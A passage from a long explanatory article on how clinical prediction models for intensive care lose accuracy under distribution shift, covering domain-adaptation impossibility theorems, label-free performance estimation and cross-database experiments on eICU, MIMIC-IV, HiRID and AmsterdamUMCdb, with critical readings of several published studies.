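| Label shift: more patients die | 15.8% | 43% | 20% |
| Covariate shift: more patients have high lactate, at the same risk as before | 6.6% | 19% | 25% |
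| Concept shift: more survivors have high lactate, perhaps after major surgery | 5.5% | 15% | 26% |

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give a more general example with a continuous input. For any model, the same data imply one error rate under covariate shift and a different one under label shift, so no method can estimate the error rate correctly in both cases.

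A hospital could easily compare its overall death rate with those in the table. It probably knows this rate even if it doesn't know which of its current patients will die. A rate near 6% would rule out the first explanation, but distinguishing 6.6% from 5.5% would take several thousand patients.

### The impossibility theorems

Garg and colleagues also considered a researcher with unlimited data, who knows exactly how inputs and outcomes are distributed at the source and how inputs are distributed at the target. They proved that this researcher can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy at the target if, and only if, the assumptions leave just one possible P(Y|X) there.

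The proof starts with two risk rules that both fit the data and constructs a model that predicts survival wherever the first rule gives a higher risk of death than the second, and death wherever it gives a lower one. That model makes more errors under the first rule than under the second, and the hospital cannot tell from the data which rule is true. Because this model is built to suit the two rules, the proof does not show that every model's error is unknowable. A rise in errors among older patients might exactly cancel a fall among younger ones, for instance, but the hospital would need a reason to believe that it did.

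An older set of theorems concerns building a model. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions: that the inputs at the two hospitals are similar, that some model in the family under consideration has a low error at both, and that only covariate shift occurs. Earlier work had shown that the first two together are enough, because for any model in the family

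|target error − source error| ≤ d + λ

Two models in the family may disagree more often on one hospital's patients than on the other's, and d is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of models. λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one model in the family can achieve. A hospital can estimate d from inputs, but λ depends on its patients' outcomes.

The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions, that the hospitals have similar inputs and that some model works at both. If either assumption is dropped, then for every learning method there is a case where it has at least an even chance of producing a model that is wrong at least half the time, however much source data and however many target inputs it has.

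The proof can use a laboratory value that always ends in an odd digit at the source hospital and an even digit at the target hospital. The values cover the same range, so a model that uses a simple cut-off cannot distinguish the hospitals, but no value occurs at both. Covariate shift requires patients with the same value to have the same risk at both hospitals. Since the hospitals share no values, this condition holds whatever happens to the target patients. In this example, all the source patients survive, but the target patients might all survive or all die, and the available data would be the same in either case.

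A doctor could reasonably answer the odd-and-even example by adding the assumption that risk changes smoothly with the inputs, so that a lactate of 4.1 carries almost the same risk as one of 4.2. This assumption helps less when a record has dozens of variables, because even the most similar patient at the other hospital may differ in several of them. Ben-David and colleagues similarly point out that if there are far more possible inputs than patients, the same inputs will rarely appear in both samples, so almost any pattern of outcomes is consistent with covariate shift.

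Their paper also warns that retraining a model with importance weights can increase its error on the target data. It constructs two cases with the same source data and the same target inputs. Weighting cuts the target error from 100% to almost zero in the first case and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the second. Covariate shift holds only in the first case, and it is impossible to tell from the inputs which case applies.

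In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) assumed covariate shift, made further strong assumptions, and still found that the number of patients required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those patients can be unlabelled patients from the target hospital, whose data are easy to collect. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a task in which every method that ignores the target's inputs fails, so unlabelled data can be necessary even when they are not sufficient.

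*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two inputs in which no amount of source data and unlabelled target data reveals which input a model should use at the target. Developers of a sepsis model face this problem if laboratory values and the pattern of tests ordered both predict sepsis at the source. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to models that return a set of plausible outcomes. Without target outcomes, a rule that is reliable for every outcome under any possible shift must return needlessly large sets under some shifts.

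### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

Most of these results allow the outcomes at the target hospital to change freely. But under pure covariate shift with overlap, or under pure label shift, only one P(Y|X) fits the data, and the calculations above give the right answer if there are enough patients. Whether either assumption is believable depends on the unit.

Covariate shift is most plausible when the inputs include nearly everything that affects the outcome and both places measure and treat patients in the same way. Two units that share a laboratory, charting software and treatment protocols might nearly meet these conditions. Covariate shift is unlikely to describe a move from eICU to MIMIC-IV, because the databases collect their data so differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume a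 fixed P(Y|X), and addresses cases where the population changes and data-quality problems appear at the same time.

A hospital can never refute covariate shift from inputs alone, as Ulichney and Coston acknowledge, because the assumption allows the distribution of inputs to change in any way. In their simulations, every estimator they compared became more biased as the simulated change in P(Y|X) grew. A hospital can test the assumption only with outcomes, by checking whether patients in narrow groups, such as older surgical patients with high lactate, die as often as similar patients did at the source.

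Label shift makes the most sense when the patient already has the condition being predicted and that condition produces the model's inputs. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) uses causes of death as an example. Their frequencies may differ between hospital and community deaths, but a given cause probably produces similar symptoms in both. Undiagnosed sepsis fits this pattern fairly well.

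A death next week does not fit label shift, because low blood pressure today contributes to the death and not the other way round. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls label shift incoherent in weather forecasting for the same reason, since today's conditions lead to tomorrow's rain. The example with death rates of 5.5% and 15.8% therefore illustrates the arithmetic, but it probably describes eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb poorly, as they also differ greatly in their share of surgical patients.

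The label shift assumption can fail for infections too. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that a flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. They call the assumptions of covariate shift and label shift unverifiable and often unrealistic.

Inputs cannot confirm label shift, but they can sometimes refute it. If label shift holds, the target's patients must resemble a mixture of the source's patients who died and those who survived. In the lactate example, the alert rate must then lie between 20% (if nobody dies) and 80% (if everyone does), so a rate of 15% in a large sample would refute label shift. Arterial saturation values are routine in eICU but rare in MIMIC-IV, and no plausible change in the death rate could cause that difference.

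Another way to get an estimate uses disagreement between models. Researchers train several models that all work well at the source, and they assume that at least one of them, h, also works well at the target. Wherever the hospital's model errs, either h makes the same error or the two disagree, so

target error ≤ share of patients on whom the model and h disagree + target error of h

Nobody knows which model is h, so the researchers use the largest disagreement they find. If that disagreement covers 8% of patients and h errs on at most 12%, the hospital's model errs on at most 20%. Measuring disagreement requires only inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a monitor on this principle in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the true outcomes.

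Assuming that h exists is close to the second assumption that Ben-David and colleagues examined. It is reasonable if the models rely on different patterns and at least one relies on something that holds at both hospitals, such as laboratory values instead of local testing habits. It does not help in the nursing-home example, because no input marks the frail patients. All the models therefore misjudge them in the same way and disagree no more than they would without the extra frailty. Methods that estimate accuracy from a model's own confidence have the same weakness, because the model computes its confidence from the inputs. These methods include one by Garg and colleagues and one for images by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*.

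### What a sample of outcomes adds

A hospital that has outcomes for a representative sample of its own patients can measure the error directly, without assuming any particular kind of shift. It needs about 800 patients to estimate an error rate near 25% to within three percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 25% from 19%. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients, and Han and colleagues find the same relation for their prediction sets. Sensitivity takes longer to measure because only patients with the outcome count. At a death rate of 5.5%, a hospital needs about 1,800 admissions to observe 100 deaths.

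The hospital can begin checking before it has collected the full sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that raises an alarm once the error has clearly risen by more than a chosen tolerance, and *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a way to test a proposed label-shift correction without fixing the sample size in advance. When outcomes arrive slowly, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* proposes using a second model to approximate them from the inputs and the first model's prediction. But a change in P(Y|X) could make the second model wrong too.

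## Experiments that train on one database and test on another

Public databases include outcomes, so researchers can measure a model's errors at a new hospital directly instead of inferring them from inputs alone. They can train a model on one database, run it unchanged on another and count the errors. Working out how many of those errors are due to the change of database takes more care than counting them.

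### The local model as a yardstick

With four databases, a team can train one model on each and test every model on all four databases, which gives a matrix of sixteen scores. Each row corresponds to a training database and each column to a test database. The diagonal cells score each model on new patients from the database it was trained on. The other cells measure direct transfer, in which a model is tested on a different database without retraining.

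Most studies subtract a model's AUROC on the target database from its AUROC on the source database. But the two scores come from different patients, and some groups of patients are easier to rank by risk than others. Almost any model will have a high AUROC in a unit that admits both dying patients and patients who only need a night of observation. Comparing the imported model with one trained on the target database is fairer, because both models then rank the same patients.

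Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction*, trained models on each of four databases and tested them on all four. The databases were eICU, MIMIC-IV, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb, which together hold 334,812 stays. Their sepsis results show why a transferred model should be compared with one trained locally. The model trained on eICU scored higher on MIMIC-IV patients (0.769) than on eICU patients (0.749), but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on MIMIC-IV patients.

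Let A(S,T) stand for the AUROC of a model trained on source S and tested on target T. The change that a reader sees along the row is then

A(S,T) − A(S,S) = [A(T,T) − A(S,S)] − [A(T,T) − A(S,T)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two local models, which reflects how much easier the outcome is to predict at the target. The second is the loss from using an imported model instead of a local one. For the sepsis model, the apparent gain of 0.020 is the difference of 0.075 between the local models minus a loss of 0.055. With an AUROC of 0.769, the imported model misranks about 23 of every 100 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, while the target's local model misranks about 18.

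A local model, trained on the target database, is an imperfect benchmark for an imported one. If the target database is small, the local model may be poor, which makes the imported model look better than it should. A local model can also rely on habits of testing and charting that have little to do with disease, which raises its score for as long as those habits last. Training can also fail, because a neural network starts from random settings and, when the outcome is rare, some runs never learn much. A team that trains its local model only once may therefore set the benchmark far too low.

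### Four databases and three outcomes

When Rockenschaub and colleagues tested models on a database other than the one they were trained on, the models usually scored lower. The largest drop, about 0.2, was for a kidney-injury model trained on AmsterdamUMCdb and tested on eICU. Scores dropped less for models trained on either American database, eICU or MIMIC-IV, especially when they were tested on the other one.

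An early preprint of the study gives slightly different figures in its summary and its results. The worst loss, for example, is 0.200 in the summary and 0.210 in the results, so small differences between the table's cells mean little. All the table's numbers come from the results. For each outcome, it shows the databases where the local model scored highest and lowest, next to a model trained on the other three databases combined.

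| Target and outcome | Local model | Model from the other three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, death | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.028 |
| HiRID, death | 0.842 | 0.791 | 0.051 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb, kidney injury | 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.029 |
| HiRID, kidney injury | 0.826 | 0.683 | 0.143 |
| MIMIC-IV, sepsis | 0.816 | 0.787 | 0.029 |
| eICU, sepsis | 0.741 | 0.711 | 0.030 |

Four of the six losses are modest, at close to 0.03. The exception is kidney injury in HiRID, where the imported model loses almost half of the local model's advantage over guessing. A hospital that knew only the typical loss would badly underestimate this one.

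The kidney-injury results also show that transfer can work far better in one direction than in the other. A model trained on the other three databases did almost as well in Amsterdam as a model trained there, but the Amsterdam model lost about 0.2 on eICU. A single measure of distance between two databases' inputs is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted both results. The comparison is inexact because the three-database model was trained on many more patients.

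Database size also complicates the finding that models trained on American data transfer better to other databases. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that European units may treat sicker patients, so models trained on their data learn from too few of the milder cases common in the United States. That is plausible, but the American databases are also much larger, and eICU contributes almost nine times as many stays to the study as AmsterdamUMCdb. A model trained on more patients would probably transfer better whatever its country. Separating the two explanations would require training on equal numbers of patients from each database.

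Moor, Bennett and colleagues had found the same pattern for sepsis in *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites* (2023), which used an earlier version of the harmonised data. Rockenschaub and colleagues report that the sepsis models also lost accuracy when they moved between databases, with the greatest loss from Europe to the United States. This is only partial confirmation because the two studies share databases and harmonisation software, so a fault in either would affect both. Moor and colleagues reduced the loss by combining several models. Rockenschaub and colleagues got a similar benefit from training one model on several databases, but special training algorithms gave no consistent improvement.

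Calibration also worsened, even where the models still ranked patients well by risk. The team first adjusted each model's outputs with isotonic regression, which replaces raw scores with the outcome rates observed among patients with similar scores, without assigning a lower risk to a higher score. The adjusted models were reasonably well calibrated on the databases they were trained on, but models trained on three databases combined often overestimated risk in the fourth.

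Differences in death rates alone would cause a model to overestimate deaths in eICU. Only 5.5% of eligible patients there died in intensive care, compared with 8.7% across the other three databases, so a model trained on those three will predict too many deaths in eICU unless someone corrects it. By the same reasoning, a model trained on the other databases should predict too few deaths in Amsterdam, which had the highest death rate, so death rates can't explain overestimation everywhere.

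### A Boston model in three other places

In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested PADS, a pair of neural networks they had trained on MIMIC-IV. One predicts death in intensive care, and the other predicts whether the patient will leave the unit within 48 hours. These outcomes depend on a hospital's practices to very different degrees. Both networks use the same 16 inputs, mostly the components of the SOFA organ-failure score along with age, type of admission and an index of chronic illness.

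The team applied the Boston networks to eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb without changes. It then trained local networks from scratch and retrained the Boston networks on local patients. The table gives the AUROC of each version. For predicting death, the AUROCs of the networks trained from scratch are medians over four or five runs.

| | eICU | HiRID | AmsterdamUMCdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death: Boston model, unchanged | 0.834 | 0.868 | 0.489 |
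| Death: local model from scratch | 0.950 | 0.971 | 0.963 |
| Death: Boston model, retrained | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Discharge: Boston model, unchanged | 0.552 | 0.570 | 0.651 |
| Discharge: local model from scratch | 0.716 | 0.759 | 0.823 |
| Discharge: Boston model, retrained | 0.698 | 0.734 | 0.815 |

The Boston mortality model scores 0.834 on eICU and 0.868 on HiRID, which Pardo and colleagues describe as transferring well. These scores look good on their own, but they are 0.116 and 0.103 below those of the local models, and these losses are considerably larger than most in the earlier table. On eICU, the Boston model misranks about 17 pairs in 100, compared with 5 for the local model.

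The discharge model loses between 0.16 and 0.19 everywhere. The paper attributes this to discharge depending on free beds, space on less intensive wards and unit policy, as well as on the patient's condition. Two patients with identical measurements may therefore have quite different chances of leaving within 48 hours if they are in different hospitals. This is a clear example of concept shift, and none of the model's inputs describe how the unit is run.

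#### The collapse in Amsterdam

The mortality score of 0.489 in Amsterdam is no better than chance. Even a crude rule based on low blood pressure should beat that among patients in their last hours. Pardo and colleagues attribute the failure to a real difference in patients and measurement practice. They rule out a mistake in units or coding because they checked how each variable maps onto the common format, and because retraining on local data restored the score.

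The first reason is a good one, but the second is not. If a variable reached the model in the wrong unit for every Amsterdam patient, retraining would fix that too, because the network would adjust to the new values. The team also recalculated the scaling of each variable from local data before retraining, while the unchanged model kept the Boston scaling. A consistent unit error would therefore have made performance collapse and then recover much as the team observed.

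Mortality models can work on AmsterdamUMCdb. Lim, Gim and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients*, trained a model in Seoul that scored 0.870 on that database without retraining, and the combined model of Rockenschaub and colleagues scored 0.819. Those models had different inputs and tasks from PADS, so their results don't prove that PADS contains an error.

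Missing inputs alone do not explain the failure either. AmsterdamUMCdb lacks one of the 16 inputs, the index of chronic illness, while HiRID lacks five, yet the score there was still 0.868. The discharge model, which uses the same 16 inputs, did better in Amsterdam than at the other two targets, which suggests that the data were not simply scrambled. The cause is still unknown, but replacing one Amsterdam variable at a time with its typical Boston value and retesting the Boston model would probably find it.

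#### What retraining added

Retraining on local data raised the Boston mortality model's score to between 0.955 and 0.986. Models trained from scratch on local data came close to that when training succeeded, so the main benefit of retraining was reliability. Training from scratch failed in one in four runs on eICU (scoring 0.773), one in four on HiRID (0.714) and one in five on MIMIC-IV, the Boston database (0.610). No runs failed on the Amsterdam data, where deaths were most common. Anyone who compared the unchanged Boston model, which scored 0.834, with only the failed eICU run would have concluded that it was better than a local model.

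The team also tried retraining only part of the network. In Amsterdam, retraining only the final layers, which turn the network's summary of a patient into a risk, gave 0.926. Retraining only the earlier part, which processes changes in measurements over time, gave 0.973, practically the same as retraining everything. So the network had to process the Amsterdam measurements differently, and retraining the final layers could not fully compensate for that.

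For discharge, training from scratch on local data scored slightly higher in the table. When Pardo and colleagues accounted for each patient contributing several predictions, the difference was tiny on eICU and reversed in Amsterdam. They still recommend local training for discharge, but they base this on what drives the outcome, not on the scores.

Other studies differ on how much an imported model helps. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared several strategies on HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and found that fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model, consistently did worse than the alternatives. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* concludes that outside models are useful only where local data are scarce. Sepsis labels depend more on local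 testing and recording than death labels do, which may be why the results for mortality look more favourable.

#### Scoring the last 48 hours

All the PADS mortality scores come from the last 48 hours of each stay. Those are the hours before death for patients who died and the hours before leaving the unit for survivors, most of whom are recovering by then. This makes the two groups easy to tell apart, but a clinician can't make the same comparison at the bedside because nobody knows in advance which 48 hours will be the last.

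Pardo and colleagues moved the window back in time to see how much the scores depend on this choice. The table gives the AUROC of the retrained models.

| Hours before death or discharge | MIMIC-IV | eICU | HiRID | AmsterdamUMCdb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.938 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.944 |
| 24 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.824 | 0.906 |
| 72 | 0.789 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.772 |

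HiRID has the highest score at the end of the stay and the lowest a day earlier, so the order of the databases depends on when the model makes its prediction. The scores for earlier predictions may be somewhat too low, since the team trained the networks only on final windows. They also come from fewer patients, because a longer lead time requires a longer stay. The team did not repeat this test with the unchanged Boston model, so that model's score of 0.834 on eICU is weak evidence of how well it would warn staff a day ahead.

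### How often researchers run such tests

The systematic review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) looked at how typical these losses are. It found 572 studies, published before mid-December 2023, that used machine learning to predict deterioration in adult intensive-care patients. Only 84 (14.7%) included a test at a geographically separate hospital that had contributed no training data. The share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% towards the end of the period.

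The AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 between the internal and the external test (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). A hospital should expect a larger loss than this average. The loss was greater than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, so the median loss was almost 0.05. The statistical model behind the average also gives less weight to extreme results, but a hospital that imports a prediction model with an extreme loss would experience that loss in full. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391.

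These figures compare each model's score on its original data with its score on external data, because too few studies also train a model on the external data. They therefore combine the loss from transfer with differences in how easy the patients are to rank. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a model trained on the external data alongside the imported model's score. They also point out that teams that planned an external test may have built more robust models. If so, the models in the other 488 studies would lose more performance on external data.

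The external tests rely heavily on the same few databases. MIMIC or eICU appears in 70 of the 84 validated studies (83.3%), and 36 of the studies used no other data. Some version of MIMIC, whose patients come from one Boston hospital, appears in 67, so the results mostly show how well models suit that hospital. Researchers may also learn its quirks and unintentionally choose methods that work on them. eICU offers less variety than its 208 hospitals might suggest, since models usually lose little performance when moved from one of those hospitals to another.

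### When a model scores higher away from home

In 5.5% of the cases in the review, the AUROC was more than 0.05 higher at the new hospital. Using a model at a new hospital should not in itself improve its performance, so a large rise means that the two tests differed in some other way.

*Interpretable gradient boosting machine model for predicting in-hospital mortality* (Chen, Yuan and Ma, 2026) describes a model trained on MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis and heart damage. The model scored 0.751 on held-out patients from MIMIC-IV, 0.924 on eICU and 0.703 at a hospital in Xinjiang, China. The paper gives two weak explanations for the rise on eICU: its data are more complete, and more of its patients died (25.5%, against 13.1% in MIMIC-IV).

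A higher death rate does not by itself raise the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Duplicating the record of every patient who died would raise the death rate and leave the AUROC unchanged. Among the Xinjiang patients, 21.5% died, far more than in MIMIC-IV, but the model did worse there. The AUROC for Xinjiang is imprecise because it is based on only 23 deaths, but its upper confidence limit of 0.841 is still well below the eICU result.

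In their general comparison, Uddin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in completeness. Lactate results and coma ratings, which feed into one of the model's main inputs, were missing more often in eICU. Chen and colleagues selected patients with troponin results, who may have had unusually full records in eICU, but they don't report figures that would show whether this was the case.

The MIMIC-IV score of 0.751 is also questionable. The paper describes a test group of 20% of its 769 patients, which would be about 154 people, roughly 20 of whom would have died. But the published sensitivities, specificities and accuracies for all eight algorithms fit a test group of 61 patients with 22 deaths, not one of 154. That group's death rate of 36% would be nearly three times the whole cohort's. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, the score may not describe how well the model ranks ordinary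 MIMIC-IV patients.

Some columns in the MIMIC-IV data also seem to have the wrong labels. The published median for haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, is 12, and the median red-cell count is 14.5. Both are impossible as typical values in the usual units, but they would be ordinary for haemoglobin and the variation in red-cell size. The red-cell count is one of the model's eight most important inputs. If eICU supplied the true count, the model was trained on one quantity and tested on another. An error like that would normally lower the score, so it doesn't explain the rise, but it makes the comparison harder to trust.

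The most likely explanation is that the eICU patients were easier to rank, perhaps because the group had a sharper divide between mild and hopeless cases. Chen and colleagues could easily have checked this with APS III, an established severity score. It reached 0.713 on their MIMIC-IV patients, and a much higher result on eICU would have suggested that the patients explained the difference. Training a model on eICU for comparison would have been an even better check. Without either, the figure of 0.924 is not evidence that the model transfers well.

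A model's AUROC can hold steady on a new database even when an important input is missing there. In *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eICU patients with sepsis and tested them on MIMIC-IV. The AUROC of their logistic regression for deaths in hospital rose from 0.699 to 0.723, although MIMIC-IV doesn't contain the model's most influential input, the APACHE IV severity score. The team replaced each missing score with the average score of the five most similar eICU patients, which gave nearly every MIMIC-IV patient the same value.

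The model scored higher on the second database despite losing its best input, almost certainly because the patients there were easier to rank. Wang and colleagues also identified sepsis differently in the two groups, because eICU had structured admission diagnoses and MIMIC-IV had only billing codes. They did not train a model on the second database for comparison, so it is unknown how much performance was lost by moving the original model there.

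Although the AUROC went up, the predicted risks were generally too low in MIMIC-IV. Hospital mortality was 18.3% among the eICU patients and 29.5% among the MIMIC-IV patients. If label shift were the only change, a well-calibrated prediction of 20% from eICU would correspond to a risk of about 32% in MIMIC-IV. A doctor who relied on the unadjusted prediction would think such patients were much safer than they were.

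### What happens to alerts

When a model performs worse after transfer, staff face more missed cases and needless alarms, but few of these experiments measure either realistically. The Seoul study by Lim and colleagues is among the more informative. Its model estimates the risk of death within 24 hours and updates whenever a new measurement arrives. The model's AUROC was 0.964 in Seoul, 0.890 on MIMIC-III, 0.886 on eICU and 0.870 on AmsterdamUMCdb.

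The fall from 0.964 to 0.886 means that misranked pairs rose from under 4 in 100 to more than 11 in 100. Alarms increased by a similar factor. In Seoul, at a threshold that caught 89% of the cases, the model produced 2.3 alarms per bed per day. The rate was more than twice that on MIMIC-III, more than three times in Amsterdam and more than four times on eICU. A 20-bed unit would have about 47 alarms a day at the Seoul rate and more than 187 at the eICU rate.

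Lim and colleagues consider this acceptable because the rate stayed below ten alarms per bed per day and below that of NEWS, a simple and widely used early-warning score. Their comparison is useful for choosing between the two systems, but it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital installed the model with the Seoul threshold, because they set the threshold in each comparison to match the sensitivity of NEWS. A hospital would need outcomes from its own patients to set the threshold this way.

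Part of the change may come from the model's use of timing. Its five most influential inputs included the time since the last vital sign and the time since the last laboratory result. These times depend on how often staff take measurements and how the software stores them, both of which vary widely between the databases.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a tolerable number of alarms either. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) describes models from a Korean hospital that made a new prediction every 12 hours and were tested at a second Korean hospital and on MIMIC-IV. With the model that had the highest AUROC (0.961), staff would have had to check between 18 and 564 alerts to find one true case. With another, whose AUROC was 0.924, they would have had to check about two.

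A model that ranks patients well can also fail because its predictions come at the wrong time. In a 2019 sepsis competition that Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues discuss, the organisers gave credit for predictions made between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, the entries' AUROC fell only slightly, but they scored worse on the organisers' measure than if they had made no predictions.

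The PADS experiment contains a similar failure. Its display sorts patients into four groups, including one for those likely to die within 48 hours. Even with locally retrained models, 54% to 85% of the patients who died, depending on the database, either never entered that group or did not stay in it. For those who entered and stayed, the median warning was one to four hours. The same models had AUROCs above 0.95. Pardo and colleagues attribute the problem to fixed cut-offs applied to poorly calibrated predicted risks, which were bunched too closely together in all four databases.

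Of the 84 validated studies in the review, 65% reported sensitivity and 54% reported positive predictive value. How useful these figures are depends on who chose the classification threshold and when. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that they chose theirs using the test patients themselves, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity possible for those patients. At that threshold, the retrained model correctly predicted 89% of deaths on eICU, and 43% of its positive predictions were correct. A hospital should expect somewhat worse results, because it has to fix its threshold before it knows who will die.

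## Comparisons of hospitals within eICU and of periods within MIMIC

Moving a model from eICU to MIMIC-IV changes too many things at once to show what causes a loss of accuracy. Researchers can change fewer things by training a model at some eICU hospitals and testing it at others, which keeps the years and the database format the same. They can also train on earlier patients in MIMIC and test on later ones, which keeps the hospital the same. Neither comparison fully isolates a single cause, because eICU hospitals kept their records differently, and one hospital's patients, staff and software can all change over a decade.

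### Models trained at many hospitals

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, expected models to do considerably worse at hospitals they had not been trained on. They selected 50,106 stays at 46 eICU hospitals, each with at least 500 stays. They trained a logistic regression on half the hospitals to predict death in hospital, then tested it separately at each of the others. Its 82 inputs were mostly vital signs and laboratory results from around the first day, and none described treatment.

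The AUROC was 0.854 on unseen patients from the training hospitals. The average at the new hospitals was only slightly lower, but individual hospitals ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. Some of this spread is chance, because a hospital with 500 stays and a death rate of 9% has only 45 deaths. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.85 at such a hospital has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Chance alone can't easily explain the score of 0.688, so the model probably did rank patients worse in at least one hospital.

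Calibration varied too. The team divided the number of deaths at each hospital by the number the model predicted, and the ratio ranged from 0.56 to 1.43. At one extreme the model predicted almost 80% too many deaths, and at the other 30% too few. (The paper calls a ratio above 1 overprediction, but by its own definition such a model predicts too few deaths.)

The team also tested whether a hospital would do better to build its own model. They set aside 500 patients from the largest test hospital (number 73 in eICU) for testing and used the rest in sets that grew by 200 patients at a time. With each set they trained a new local model and recalibrated the imported one, which corrects its predicted risks without changing how it ranks patients. The imported model scored 0.849 throughout. The local model started at 0.614 and reached only 0.796 after 2,400 patients, although the team had expected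 it to overtake the imported model. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

Local models usually performed best in Rockenschaub and colleagues' experiments, but those models learned from whole databases with tens of thousands of stays. A single hospital has far fewer. At 5% mortality, 2,400 patients include about 120 deaths, which is not many for a model with 82 inputs.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, found equally good transfer between regions of the United States. They trained a neural network on eICU patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They tested it on patients from the South, which they chose because its patients looked the most distinctive. The model had an AUROC of 0.879 there, compared with 0.852 for a model trained only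 on southern patients. Adding southern patients to the training data from the other three regions brought no measurable benefit (AUROC 0.878). They concluded that the South probably did not represent a real distribution shift for this model.

They then created shifts on purpose. In one experiment, they gave the model an invented yes-or-no input that matched the patient's outcome, except in some patients for whom they reversed it. In the South, they reversed it for 90% of patients, so it was usually wrong. The result depended on how reliable the input had been in the three training regions.

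| Share of patients with the input reversed, training regions | AUROC in the South |
|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 0.305 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.694 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.865 |

In the first row, the model learned to rely on an input that was nearly always right in training, and it ranked southern patients worse than chance. In the last row, the input was useless on average across the training regions, so the model gave it little weight and its performance dropped only slightly.

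A second experiment used sex instead of an invented input. The team selectively removed patients so that mortality in the Midwest was 80% for men and 5% for women, while in the South it was 10% for men and 50% for women. The AUROC in the South was 0.652 when the model was given each patient's sex and 0.766 when it was not. Leaving out the misleading input helped, but the model could still partly infer sex from the other measurements. The experiments show what kind of difference between regions would make a pooled model fail, but real eICU regions don't differ this much.

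### Models trained at one hospital

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from the same database. After exclusions, they had 70,126 hospitalisations at 179 hospitals. Their logistic regression used first-day values of 14 inputs from SAPS II, an established severity score. To compare single hospitals, they trained a model at each of the ten largest and tested it at the other nine. They then pooled all the hospitals into four regions and repeated the comparison.

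The table gives medians. A "generalisation gap" is the score on new data minus the score on held-out patients from the training hospital or region. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A lower slope means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

| | Single hospitals | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled from each | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| AUROC on new data | 0.801 | 0.804 |
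| Generalisation gap in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Middle half of the gaps | −0.065 to +0.032 | −0.017 to +0.016 |
| Calibration slope on new data | 0.853 | 0.968 |

The typical loss between single hospitals is small, but a quarter of the transfers lost more than 0.065. Another quarter gained more than 0.032, probably because the new hospital's patients were easier to rank. Models trained at hospital 73, which has an unusually low death rate, had a median gap of −0.087, a much larger loss than the overall median. But when the model of Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, trained at many other hospitals, was used at hospital 73, it beat the local one.

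#### Differences between patient groups

Singh and colleagues also compared how often the models missed deaths among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken as one group, and among all other patients. The models did not use race as an input. The share of deaths that a model missed differed between the two groups by a median of 9.3 percentage points for single hospitals and 4.0 for regions, and neither group consistently fared worse. A hospital could not tell from a model's AUROC and calibration slope whether the difference was large, so it would have to check each group separately.

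However, much of the measured difference could be chance. The medians ignore the direction of each difference, so random errors cannot cancel out. If 7% of patients died, a fifth of all patients belonged to the first group, and a model missed a quarter of the deaths in both groups, samples of 1,631 patients would still show a typical difference of about seven points, and samples of 5,000 about four. For two of the larger regional differences, from the Midwest to the West and from the Northeast to the West, the published 95% intervals include zero. At one of the ten hospitals, only 74 patients belonged to the first group, and probably only a handful of them died.

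### Why the two sets of results differ

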